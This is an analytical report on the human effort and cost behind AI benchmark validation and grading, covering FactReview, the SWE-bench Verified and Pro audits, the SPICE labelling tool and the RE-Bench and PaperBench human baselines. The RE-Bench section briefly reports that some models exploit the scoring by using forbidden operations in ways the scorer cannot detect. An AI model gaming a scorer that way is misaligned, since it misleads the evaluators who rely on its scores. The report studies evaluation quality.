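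It is not known how much accuracy graders lose at 20 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test other limits on the same submissions, and the published accounts of DevAI and PaperBench don't report such an experiment either. Existing timing records can't be used to measure the loss, because difficult submissions take longer and also cause more mistakes, so slow reviews could look less accurate even if the extra time helped. Researchers would have to randomly assign graders limits such as 10, 20 or 60 minutes and compare their verdicts with a much more thorough review. The sample would need many submissions with subtle flaws, because nearly every grader would reject a corrupted file under any of these limits.

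### FactReview: more issues found in less time

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of scientific peer review, offers indirect evidence. It presents a tool that extracts a paper's claims and checks them against earlier research, the paper's own derivations and, where possible, the results of running its code. The tool marks each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and links to the evidence.

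Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers. Each paper received three reviews by different people: one without help, one with a report from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one with a FactReview report. The order of the conditions was balanced across reviewers. Review time was counted from opening the paper to submitting the review, including time spent reading any report and checking its evidence.

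| Condition | Known issues found per paper | Time | Minutes per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 5.6 | 95.6 minutes | 17.1 |
| Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 minutes | 4.7 |
| FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 minutes | 2.6 |

Reviewers with FactReview found 68% more issues in 74% less time. A long review is therefore not necessarily a thorough one. Much of the unaided reviewers' time probably went into looking for problems, and a report that says where to look removes much of that work. The saving of 71 minutes is worth $118 at $100 an hour, while the tool's model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper. (For papers on which it completed an experiment, the total was $14.40.)

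Yue and colleagues recorded reviewing time but did not control it. Reviewers stopped when they chose to, and the fast ones had a tool that the slow ones lacked. The study therefore doesn't show that less time makes reviewers more accurate, or that a 25-minute limit would be harmless. At their average pace, unaided reviewers would have found only about 1.5 issues in 24.8 minutes, though they might have found more if the easiest issues come first. Separating the effect of time from the effect of the tool would require groups with and without the tool at each time limit.

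The list of known issues also favours FactReview. Its software proposed the initial list of claims for each paper. Annotators then checked the list against the paper, removed invalid claims, added missing ones and decided which had problems. Reviewers got credit only for issues on the final list, so valid criticisms missing from it didn't count. FactReview reports directed readers to the kinds of claims most likely to be on the list. The adjudicators who matched findings to the list didn't know which reviewers had help, but this doesn't correct a bias in the list.

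The lists also contained many more issues than the reviews did. The published totals imply an average of at least 23 issues per paper across the 60 papers from which Yue and colleagues drew the 36. If the 36 papers are typical, even reviewers with FactReview reported at most about 41% of the issues. That may be reasonable, since reviewers normally raise the most important problems rather than all of them. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers were right.

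A separate check depends less on the tool's list. Adjudicators examined the issues unaided reviewers had raised and kept those the evidence supported. FactReview's reports contained 77.2% of these issues and Codex's contained 68.4%. Participants also accepted 84.6% of the additional findings in FactReview's reports after checking the evidence, compared with 72.9% for Codex. These results make FactReview's advantage more credible, but a reviewer who tried to save time by checking only its findings would miss nearly a quarter of the valid issues that people found on their own.

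Grading an agent's work differs from this task. Only 8 of the 36 papers were AI-generated, and the reviewers had no human deliverable for comparison. They were also collecting issues, whereas an RLI grader needs only one serious flaw to reject a submission. A tool that flagged suspicious files, such as a picture that doesn't match its 3D model, could speed up rejections. It would help less with accepting good work, because it might list no flaws only because it had missed them.

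## SWE-bench Verified: expert hours spent on checking the problems

For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, experts spent their hours validating the problems and their tests. Unit tests grade every run, and no expert reads the result. The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, requires up to three people to review every submission.

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from SWE-bench, an academic benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each problem starts with an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a change. The project's developers resolved it with a pull request, a package of changed code and new tests. An agent gets the issue text and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests, which the developers wrote with their own fix in mind.

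### The 2024 campaign

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen problems. OpenAI's engineers first tested applicants on 50 problems they had carefully labelled themselves. Those who passed weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects the problems came from, but they had time to get to know the code. Three people labelled each problem separately, for a total of 5,097 sets of labels, or about 55 per developer.

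OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked for two ratings from 0 to 3:

| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | They accept every possible solution |
| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible interpretation | They accept most correct solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and it is unclear what a solution would look like | They may reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
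| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

Annotators had to judge each issue from its text alone, without following links or reading the discussion below it, because the agent wouldn't see those either. They explained each rating in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix, reported any other major flaw, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

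OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels on each scale and dropped a problem if that label was 2 or 3 on either scale, so a single annotator could remove a problem. Annotators flagged the issue text in 38.3% of problems and the tests in 61.1%. Counting other flaws as well, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems, which left about 539. To get to 500, it kept as many problems as possible that would take over an hour to fix and drew the rest at random.

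A rule this strict also removes sound problems. In a hypothetical case where three annotators each wrongly flagged 10% of the sound problems, and their errors were independent, the rule would remove about 27% of them. OpenAI accepted this loss in return for more confidence in the problems that remained. The best score with GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among problems of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed impossible problems and not just hard ones.

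### A problem that fails both checks

The annotation instructions give issue 14520 from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, as an example of a bad problem. A user noticed that a text-processing tool accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and ended the report by asking whether they were missing something.

A programmer who reads only this text can't tell whether the maintainers want the setting to work, want it removed, or intended the current behaviour. The issue text therefore gets a rating of 2 under the instructions.

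The maintainers decided to retire the setting. Their test passes only if the tool shows a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will disappear) with exact wording that names versions 0.22 and 0.24. They had settled on that wording in a discussion the agent cannot see. An agent would fail if it made the setting work, or if it guessed the maintainers' decision but worded the warning differently. The tests get a rating of 3 in the instructions.

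Either rating would have been enough to drop the problem. By contrast, one problem that OpenAI kept is a report that a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test runs the function on that same input and checks the answer. In OpenAI's published annotations, this problem has a score of 0 on both scales.

### Where the estimate of 2,265 hours comes from

OpenAI's announcement and instructions don't say how long the work took. The usual figure, 2,265.3 engineer-hours, is an estimate by Oliva and colleagues, a team at Huawei that later built a tool to automate this kind of labelling. It implies:

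> 2,265.3 hours ÷ 1,699 problems = 80 minutes per problem
>
> 80 minutes ÷ 3 labels = 27 minutes per label
>
> 2,265.3 hours ÷ 500 problems = 4.5 hours per problem kept

The total is an estimate, despite its decimal, calculated by multiplying 1,699 problems by four people and 20 minutes each. The fourth person is a moderator who settles disagreements, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention one, and its rule of taking the most severe label leaves little disagreement to settle. Without the moderator, the estimate falls to 1,699 hours, and the time per label is 20 minutes instead of 27.

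The Huawei team estimates that manual labelling costs around $100,000 per 1,000 problems. At that rate, labelling all 1,699 problems would cost about $170,000, or $75 for each of the 2,265.3 hours. The 20-minute figure may be too low, since the team needed 20 to 40 minutes per problem when it applied OpenAI's scales to another dataset.

| Assumption | Total hours | Hours per problem kept | Cost at $75 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
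|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, 20 minutes each | 1,699 | 3.4 | $127,425 | $169,900 |
| Three labels and a moderator, 20 minutes each | 2,265 | 4.5 | $169,900 | $226,530 |
| Three labels, 40 minutes each | 3,398 | 6.8 | $254,850 | $339,800 |

These totals exclude the time spent training the annotators, labelling the first 50 problems and learning the 12 codebases. The campaign took many expert hours, but hand-grading five models on PaperBench would take more than the highest total in the table.

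### Annotators often disagreed

Oliva and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha from OpenAI's published labels. It was 0.41 for the tests. For the clarity of the issue text, their paper gives 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. All three values are far below the usual minimum of 0.67.

To calculate agreement, the team reduced the four labels to two verdicts, acceptable (0 or 1) and unacceptable (2 or 3). The alphas and the shares of problems that at least one annotator flagged together imply that any two annotators gave the same verdict on 75% to 79% of issue texts and 71% to 73% of tests. The alpha is lower for the issue texts, even though annotators agreed on them slightly more often, because chance alone would produce about 70% agreement on the texts and a little over 50% on the tests.

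OpenAI kept only problems that all three annotators had passed, so the low alphas matter less than they would with one label per problem. With this much disagreement, though, a fourth annotator would probably have objected to some of the 500 selected problems.

Hiring people who know the projects would not end the disagreement. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of three of the projects review proposed fixes. METR included 47 of the original human fixes without identifying them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged every one. Some of the gap may be because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't use their normal automated checks.

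### The February 2026 audit

Flaws remained in the 500 problems. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, checked by hand 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 (35%) to be invalid, and from this estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

OpenAI then carried out a larger review, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently. Whenever one of them flagged a flaw, another team checked it again.

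The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked features that the issue text never mentioned.
- The other 7 problems had miscellaneous flaws.

One of the narrow tests is for a problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagram tool show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developers happened to write in their fix. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check anything.

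A SymPy problem shows the other fault. The original pull request fixed three issues in one function, but the benchmark's description covers only the third. The tests cover all three, so an agent that follows the description exactly can still fail.

OpenAI doesn't report how long the reviews took. With six reviews for each of the 138 problems, there were at least 828 reviews. These would take 276 hours at 20 minutes each, or 828 hours at an hour each, not counting the second team's work.

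### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's error rate

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model often failed them, and unfair tests can cause such failures. The flaw rate should therefore be much higher among these problems than among the other 362. The audit doesn't support applying the 59.4% flaw rate to all 500 problems, which would give 297 flawed ones.

If the auditors were right about the 82 problems, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed. The audit sets no useful upper limit because it didn't examine the other 362 problems. If o3 solved a problem reliably, the tests must accept at least one solution, but they might also accept wrong ones. The model might also have memorised the original fix.

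Memorisation seems to have helped some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue text doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning stated from memory that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible without such knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, only 2.7 percentage points lower, so the benchmark could measure little further progress.

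The minimum of 16.4% is well above the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's review, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still quotes the earlier range there.

Maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This is weak evidence against the audit's findings, because a patch can be wrong even when the tests are unfair, and METR notes that it didn't choose these patches at random. Even in a random sample of 27 issues, one such case would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

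The study's main result was that maintainers accepted agents' work at a rate about 24 percentage points below the test scores, after an adjustment for how often they rejected human fixes. Many rejections were about code quality, which the tests were never meant to measure, but in other cases the fix didn't work or broke other code. The 2024 annotation included little about tests that accept bad solutions. Its section on tests, headed "False Negatives", is mainly about whether the tests reject good solutions. Annotators could report tests that were too easy to pass only as "too broad" or under other issues.

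### The July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The next day, a critic posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems done with help from Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. One test required a wrong answer because the benchmark had copied it from a version of the project that still contained the bug.

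OpenAI's own audit followed in July. As described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it combined automated and human review:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a competent programmer could fill. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement.
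3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view from the task description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis or a model's transcript. Disagreements and low-confidence cases went to further review.

The researcher and the agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). For tasks that the agents' review had assigned to a category of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the review's 74% of the time. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

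At five reviews per task, the filter reduced the expert work from 3,655 reviews for all 731 tasks to 1,430 for 286 tasks. OpenAI doesn't report the hours, but at 20 minutes per review, this would be 477 hours instead of 1,218. No engineer looked at the other 445 tasks, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

The filter may have missed many tasks with lenient tests, because a lenient test passes bad solutions and so, unlike a strict one, produces no failure to investigate. Weak test coverage was the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. In the critic's random sample, which didn't depend on such a filter, weak test coverage was the most common fault.

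### More time, more reviewers or a better place to look?

The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found flaws in 82 problems that three annotators had passed. The audit had more people review each problem than the 2024 campaign did, and unlike that campaign, it covered only problems that a strong model often failed. The reviewers may also have spent longer on each problem, but without published times, nobody can tell whether extra time helped them find the flaws.

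The additional reviewers probably helped. If each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of noticing a certain flaw, three reviewers will all miss it 12.5% of the time, and six will all miss it 1.6% of the time. Mia Glaese, who worked on the original campaign, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that three reviews were necessary and that "maybe we should have done more".

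But adding reviewers is a weak remedy for a flaw that is hard to notice. If each reviewer has only a 10% chance of finding it, three will find it 27% of the time and six 47%. Raising each reviewer's chance to 50% would let three find it 87.5% of the time, using half the expert hours of six.

Olivia Watkins of OpenAI told Latent Space that flaws are much easier to find with a strong agent's best attempt at hand. In one pylint problem, an annotator in 2024 had to notice an unfamiliar name in the test code and check that the issue text didn't mention it. An auditor who has a model's failed attempt sees an error message that names the missing function. Watkins believed the auditors had been able to see the models' solutions, though she wasn't certain.

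The annotators could have found these flaws without this help. Their instructions warned them about function names that appear in the tests but not in the issue, and they had a link to the original pull request, which showed that the SymPy fix covered three issues. Some may have noticed the flaws but rated them 1, which was not enough to drop a problem. The published labels would show how often that happened among the 82.

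Brand and Denain's review also suggests that failures help identify invalid problems. They found that 14 of 40 problems (35%) were invalid, although all 40 had passed three annotators. OpenAI's auditors found a higher share, 59.4%, even though Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict. OpenAI's extra reviewers may explain part of this difference, but the two reviews also covered different sets of problems.

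The SWE-bench Pro audit could better distinguish between these explanations because its engineers formed an opinion before they saw the automated analysis or a transcript. OpenAI hasn't reported how often they changed their minds afterwards. Even if it had, the comparison would be limited because the filter had already used model attempts to choose the tasks.

On the available evidence, model failures were probably the most useful addition, mainly because they showed which problems to review. Reviewing all 1,699 original problems six times, at 20 minutes per review, would have taken 3,398 hours, about 12 times the 276 hours for the 138 problems in the audit.

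This shortcut would have worked much less well for OpenAI in 2024. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 problems, and at most 82 of those had known flaws, so reviewers checking its failures would have found no known flaw in at least three quarters of them. Failures become a better guide to flawed problems as models improve, so part of the validation work has to wait until the benchmark has been in use for some time.

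## SWE-Gym: a second team repeats the annotation and automates it

Oliva and colleagues, the Huawei team that put the SWE-bench Verified annotation at 2,265 hours, tried the same job on SWE-Gym with seven people instead of OpenAI's 93. SWE-Gym is a collection of software problems in the SWE-bench format that researchers also use to train agents. The team wanted to know whether outsiders could apply OpenAI's two scales to other projects, and how much work it would take. After labelling 840 problems, they decided that manual annotation was not worth the effort and built a tool called SPICE to replace it.

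### 882 hours for 840 problems

All seven annotators were software-engineering researchers with at least three years of professional development experience. They calibrated for one week by reading OpenAI's published labels and explanations and meeting daily to resolve conflicts. The labelling then took seven weeks, with at least one meeting a week. Two people rated the issue text and tests of each problem, which typically took 20 to 40 minutes. Learning a new project often took up to two more hours, even with model-written summaries of its structure.

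> 882 person-hours ÷ 840 problems = 63 minutes per problem
>
> 63 minutes ÷ 2 annotators = 31.5 minutes per annotator

At $75 an hour, the rate the team uses in its estimates, the 882 hours come to $66,150. The hour total may leave out some work. Labelling alone would take 840 hours at 30 minutes per rating, which leaves 42 hours, but seven weekly one-hour meetings for seven people would take 49.

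All the annotators reported significant burnout, though nobody measured it. The team blames the mental effort and how unrewarding the work was. Long hours don't explain it, since the 882 hours averaged 18 hours a week per annotator.

A moderator to settle disagreements would have added an estimated 25%, or about 220 hours. A moderator who spent as long as an annotator on every problem would have added 50%, so the estimate is consistent with one who reviews about half of the problems.

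### Agreement on unfamiliar projects

Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.67 every week on both scales, ranging from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue texts and from −0.012 to 0.39 for the tests. In the worst week, two researchers with the same training agreed on the tests no more often than expected by chance.

Many of that week's problems came from SQLGlot, a library that translates between SQL dialects, which the annotators didn't know well. Agreement on tests was higher in the first week, when many problems came from pydantic, a project they had already discussed in depth.

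Unfamiliarity matters most when judging the tests, because the annotator has to imagine other correct fixes and decide whether the tests would accept them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. A date-selection widget crashed when someone entered a huge year, and the only change requested in the issue was that it stop crashing. The test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0". When a date is invalid for some other reason, the widget simply gives back what the user entered, but a fix that did the same for a huge year would fail. Someone who knows the widget will see that the test is unfair, but a newcomer may think "0-0-0" is the obvious answer.

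The evidence for this explanation is a contrast between two weeks, and the annotators were also more tired by the fourth week than in the first. Still, it is plausible that such labelling needs people who actively work on each project, as the team concludes. Using only such people would make large campaigns even harder to staff, and METR's study of maintainers suggests it wouldn't end the disagreement.

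### How SPICE labels a problem

SPICE has separate pipelines for the issue text and the tests. Each runs three times and takes the majority label, or the median if all three differ. This is more lenient than OpenAI's rule, which let a single annotator remove a problem.

The issue pipeline strips each issue's formatting and sends the text to a language model with a checklist of common faults, such as vague wording or missing steps to reproduce the bug. To write the checklist, Oliva and colleagues used a model to look for patterns in the explanations OpenAI's annotators gave for 20 issues on which they had agreed. Adding worked examples to the prompt often confused the model, so the final prompt has none.

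Judging tests requires knowledge of the code, so the second pipeline uses Aider, an open-source programming assistant:

1. SPICE writes a prompt that explains the rating scale.
2. It directs Aider to the files that the reference fix and the new tests change.
3. Aider adds a condensed map of the whole project and sends everything to a language model.
4. A small model extracts the score from the answer.

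When the model finds the tests less than perfect, it also has to describe a valid fix that the tests would reject. Its explanations average 420 words, compared with 58 for the human annotators.

### 87.3% and 68.5% accuracy

The team tested SPICE on 110 of the problems that OpenAI's developers had labelled, using the majority of the three human labels as the reference. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate model on issue texts, at 87.3%, and DeepSeek's reasoning model was the most accurate on tests, at 68.5%.

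The 87.3% is about what a program would score by calling every issue text clear, because most of them are. In OpenAI's data, all three annotators passed about 62% of the issue texts and all three rejected fewer than 4%. Together with the published alpha, these shares imply that the majority rejected only 11% to 14% of the texts. For the tests, the same calculation gives a baseline of about 62%.

| | Issue texts | Tests |
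|---|---|---|
| SPICE with its best model | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| Passing every problem (estimate) | about 87% | about 62% |
| One more human annotator (estimate) | about 80% | about 75% |

The last row assumes that a new annotator would object as often as the original ones, and about as consistently. Both estimates are for all 1,699 labelled problems, while the team sampled its 110 problems almost evenly across projects. Even so, the first column shows that accuracy is the wrong measure here, since a program that never reads the issue scores higher than a careful person. SPICE may do better than such a program at finding unclear issues, but the published accuracy can't show whether it does.

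The team also reviewed 48 of SPICE's results by hand. Two people read each label and its explanation and said whether they agreed, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers agreed with SPICE on about 93.5% of issue texts and 60% of tests. The 60% is poor given that they had seen SPICE's answer first, which should have made them more likely to agree. With only 48 problems, the true figure for tests could be from about 46% to 73%. SPICE was often too strict, rejecting simple tests that were valid. Oliva and colleagues therefore recommend human review of its test labels.

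A later rerun gives a clearer picture. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) presents a rival tool and tests SPICE on problems where all the human annotators agreed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the published rates imply these counts for the Python problems:

| | Flawed problems found | Sound problems wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Issue texts | 18 of 18 | 81 of 282 |
| Tests | 50 of 56 | 26 of 109 |

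SPICE did quite well on the tests, labeling about 81% of them correctly. It missed no problems in the issue texts, but more than four fifths of its flags there were false alarms. The rival tool, which learns from past human labels, raised fewer false alarms on both the tests and the issue texts.

False alarms are easier to tolerate in a training set than in a small benchmark because there are more problems to draw from. When the same researchers used SPICE to filter 5,000 problems for training, it discarded 4,124. A model trained on the rest solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4% for one trained on the unfiltered set. That gap may be noise, but the filtered set had only a quarter as many training examples.

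### Recomputing the $5.10

Oliva and colleagues claim that SPICE labels 1,000 problems for $5.10, compared with about $100,000 for human experts. The human figure uses the same assumptions as the 2,265-hour estimate. The team's own annotation cost about $79,000 per 1,000 problems at $75 an hour with only two people per problem, so $100,000 is reasonable and perhaps a little low.

The $5.10 figure is wrong. The paper reports that a test assessment uses a median of 75,000 input tokens and 4,700 output tokens, but its price table, which is supposed to cover both issues and tests, lists only 9,486 input tokens. That is exactly three times 3,162, a token count the paper reports for issue texts, so the team probably counted three passes over the issue and left out the input for the tests. The dollar amounts in the table are too low even for 9,486 tokens and match a single count of 3,162. The team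 also seems to have priced DeepSeek's output at the input rate of $0.55 per million tokens instead of the list price for output, $2.19.

With the token counts from the text, the tests for 1,000 problems cost:

> 75 million tokens × $0.55 per million + 4.7 million × $2.19 per million = $41.25 + $10.29 = $51.54

The issue texts add only a dollar or two. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 75,000 tokens cover one pass or all three, and its limitations section gives another cost, $0.51 per problem.

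| Basis | Cost per 1,000 problems | Human cost ÷ SPICE cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published claim | $5.10 | 19,600 |
| 75,000 input tokens cover all three passes | about $53 | about 1,900 |
| 75,000 input tokens for each pass | about $160 | about 600 |
| $0.51 per problem | $510 | about 200 |
| GPT-4o for the tests, 75,000 tokens for each pass | about $710 | about 140 |

The claimed cost is therefore too low by a factor of at least ten, but SPICE is still far cheaper than people. Even a single annotator who spent 20 minutes on each problem would cost $25,000. Cheaper models have since brought the real cost close to the original claim. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* used SPICE to label the 5,000 training problems for $38.42, or $7.68 per 1,000.

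A larger omission is the human review that the team recommends. If one person spends 20 minutes checking each problem, the review costs $25,000 per 1,000 problems, and the saving falls from over 99% to about 75%. The reviewers said SPICE's explanations let them spot its mistakes quickly, but there are no timings to confirm this. Four people made 96 reviews in two days, which would be 40 minutes per review if they worked eight-hour days on nothing else.

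A team could save expert time by reviewing only the labels for which SPICE's three explanations disagree. For test labels that reviewers rejected, the explanations agreed no better than chance (alpha −0.059), compared with an alpha of 0.45 for those they accepted. This approach would miss any mistake that the model makes all three times.

### Testing a tool against unreliable labels

Oliva and colleagues argue for automation partly because human labels are so inconsistent. But low agreement among people doesn't show that a model labels better, and it weakens the evidence for SPICE, because SPICE's accuracy figures depend on those same labels.

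The labels are still good enough for a rough comparison, because a human annotator can be scored against the majority in the same way as SPICE. On tests, SPICE scored 68.5%, below the estimated 75% for one more human annotator. With a sample of 110 problems, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so SPICE may have been as good as a person, but the results don't suggest it was better. The team says it cared more about cost, consistency and explanations that people can check than about very high accuracy. Consistency alone is a weak argument, since a program that passes every problem is perfectly consistent.

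Using only unanimous labels removes much of the noise, but not the errors that annotators share. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two researchers reread the unanimous labels and removed 148 Python problems from the test-rating data, nearly all because the tests required an exact error message that was not in the issue. All three of OpenAI's annotators had passed these tests, and the 148 made up about 22% of the tests with three passes. Some annotators may have considered the wording a minor gap, which OpenAI's scale allows. Dropping unclear cases also makes the remaining evaluation easier for any tool.

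On 644 problems that both had checked, SPICE flagged 143 and *PAIChecker* (2026), a tool that looks for mismatches between an issue and its fix, flagged 281. Both tools flagged 78 of the same problems, and about 62 would be expected by chance. The tools look for different faults, so the small overlap doesn't show which of them is wrong, and comparing them can't replace good labels.

Aggarwal and Hu found a measure that depends less on anyone's opinion. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rate whether a problem's tests demand details that the issue leaves open, and flagged a problem only if both models said its tests did. This flagged 117 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed review by three human annotators. Claude then loosened the tests for the flagged problems, and Aggarwal and Hu reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests written for the fix.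 With the looser tests, 61% passed.

Loosening a test lets more patches pass even when the original test was fair. To measure this effect, the researchers had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flags identify unfair tests, though Claude was both one of the judges and the model that rewrote the tests. Rating 1,343 problems cost $94, or about $70 per 1,000, and needed no new human labels.

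A patch that passes the looser tests may still be wrong, and the researchers read only a few of the 1,331 that passed. If each patch took 20 minutes, one expert could check a random sample of 100 in about 33 hours, less than 4% of the time the seven annotators spent on SWE-Gym.

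## RE-Bench: expert hours spent on human baselines

A program scores every attempt at RE-Bench's seven research-engineering tasks. METR spent its expert hours on the human baseline, in which people with relevant experience worked on the same tasks for about eight hours each.

RE-Bench's raw scores can rank two agents, but judging whether either did well requires knowing what a competent person achieves in a working day. One task is to write a fast GPU program that computes running totals, and the score is the logarithm of the time it takes on 100 billion inputs. Another is to build a text model without division or exponentiation, and the score measures how badly it predicts unseen text.

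RE-Bench's human baselines only need to be collected once. If three people attempted each of the seven tasks for eight hours, the baselines would take 168 expert-hours, or $16,800 at $100 an hour. Grading a single model by hand on PaperBench takes at least 720 hours.

People still have some work to do when a program scores the runs. METR staff and software flag runs in which a model may have exploited the scoring, and several reviewers check them, according to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In RE-Bench's restricted text-model task, some models use the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the scoring program can't detect.

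### From eight-hour attempts to a pass mark

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined RE-Bench with two other sets of tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The calculation requires a length for every task and a success or failure for every run.

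In HCAST, which supplied most of the longer tasks, people worked towards a target score, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. In RE-Bench, people had a fixed time to get the highest score they could, so every task counts as eight hours long. The pass mark is the mean score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

Suppose five experts score 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on an eight-hour task (the numbers are invented). The pass mark is their mean, 0.6, so an agent that scores 0.65 counts as having completed the task, while two of the five experts do not. With so few people, the choice of one expert can change the result. If the weakest expert had scored 0.9 instead of 0.3, the pass mark would be 0.72 and the agent would fail.

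The verdicts then go into a logistic curve:

> probability of success = σ(β × (log of the agent's horizon − log of the task's length))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent's horizon equals the task's length, its probability of success is 50%. With natural logarithms and β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would pass an eight-hour task 20% of the time. A pass mark that is too high makes agents fail more often, which lowers their estimated horizons.

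Kwa and colleagues used 807 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours across all three sets of tasks. At $100 an hour, that time would cost $252,900. Nearly all of it went into 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, about 4.5 hours each, because the third set contains tasks that take seconds.

### AI tools, incentives and newcomers

RE-Bench's human baseliners had access to AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised their scores. If the tools had added 0.1 to every human score in the example, the pass mark would be 0.7, and the agent with 0.65 would fail.

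Whether this is a bias depends on the question. A company that wants to know if an agent can replace an engineer should compare it with an engineer who has the usual tools. It is a bigger problem for measuring progress over several years, because the tools keep improving and a baseline collected today would probably be higher than the original.

HCAST's baseliners also earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, which gave them a reason to guess or to give up early and move on to a more promising task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the humans themselves, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task, and they consider this figure artificially low. RE-Bench's fixed working time should reduce the problem, since nobody could finish sooner by reaching a target.

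The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how sensitive some comparisons are to the human baseline. Its discussion considers a scenario in which well-motivated people do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, measured by where its success curve crosses the human one, would then be 35.9 minutes. The estimated date for reaching human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

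Hired experts are also new to the work. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real issues from METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One missing-file error took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The gap should be smaller on RE-Bench because its tasks are self-contained. But its baseline still reflects the performance of capable outsiders, and a specialist who does this work every week might score higher in the same eight hours.

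### PaperBench's best of three

PaperBench's human baseline gave people much more time, with up to four weeks of part-time work. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. They screened candidates by CV and a technical test. They collected three independent attempts on each of four papers and assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about. Participants could use AI assistants.

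After the first week, the team graded the attempts and extended only the best one for each paper. Running all twelve attempts for 48 hours would have taken 576 expert hours. If the eight dropped attempts each took 12 hours (an assumption), the total was about 264, because three of the extended attempts reached 48 hours and the fourth ended at 24. But the rule may drop a slow starter who would have ended with the highest score, and human scores did rise slowly in the early hours.

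The tracked hours also include time when experiments ran unattended, such as overnight, so they overstate the labour. A budget based on 48 paid hours per attempt would probably be too high. However, PaperBench also requires grading the human submissions against its rubrics, which RE-Bench avoids by using scoring programs.

On the three papers with 48-hour attempts, the human score, taken from the best of three people, was 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a typical participant would have had a smaller lead over o1, or perhaps none.

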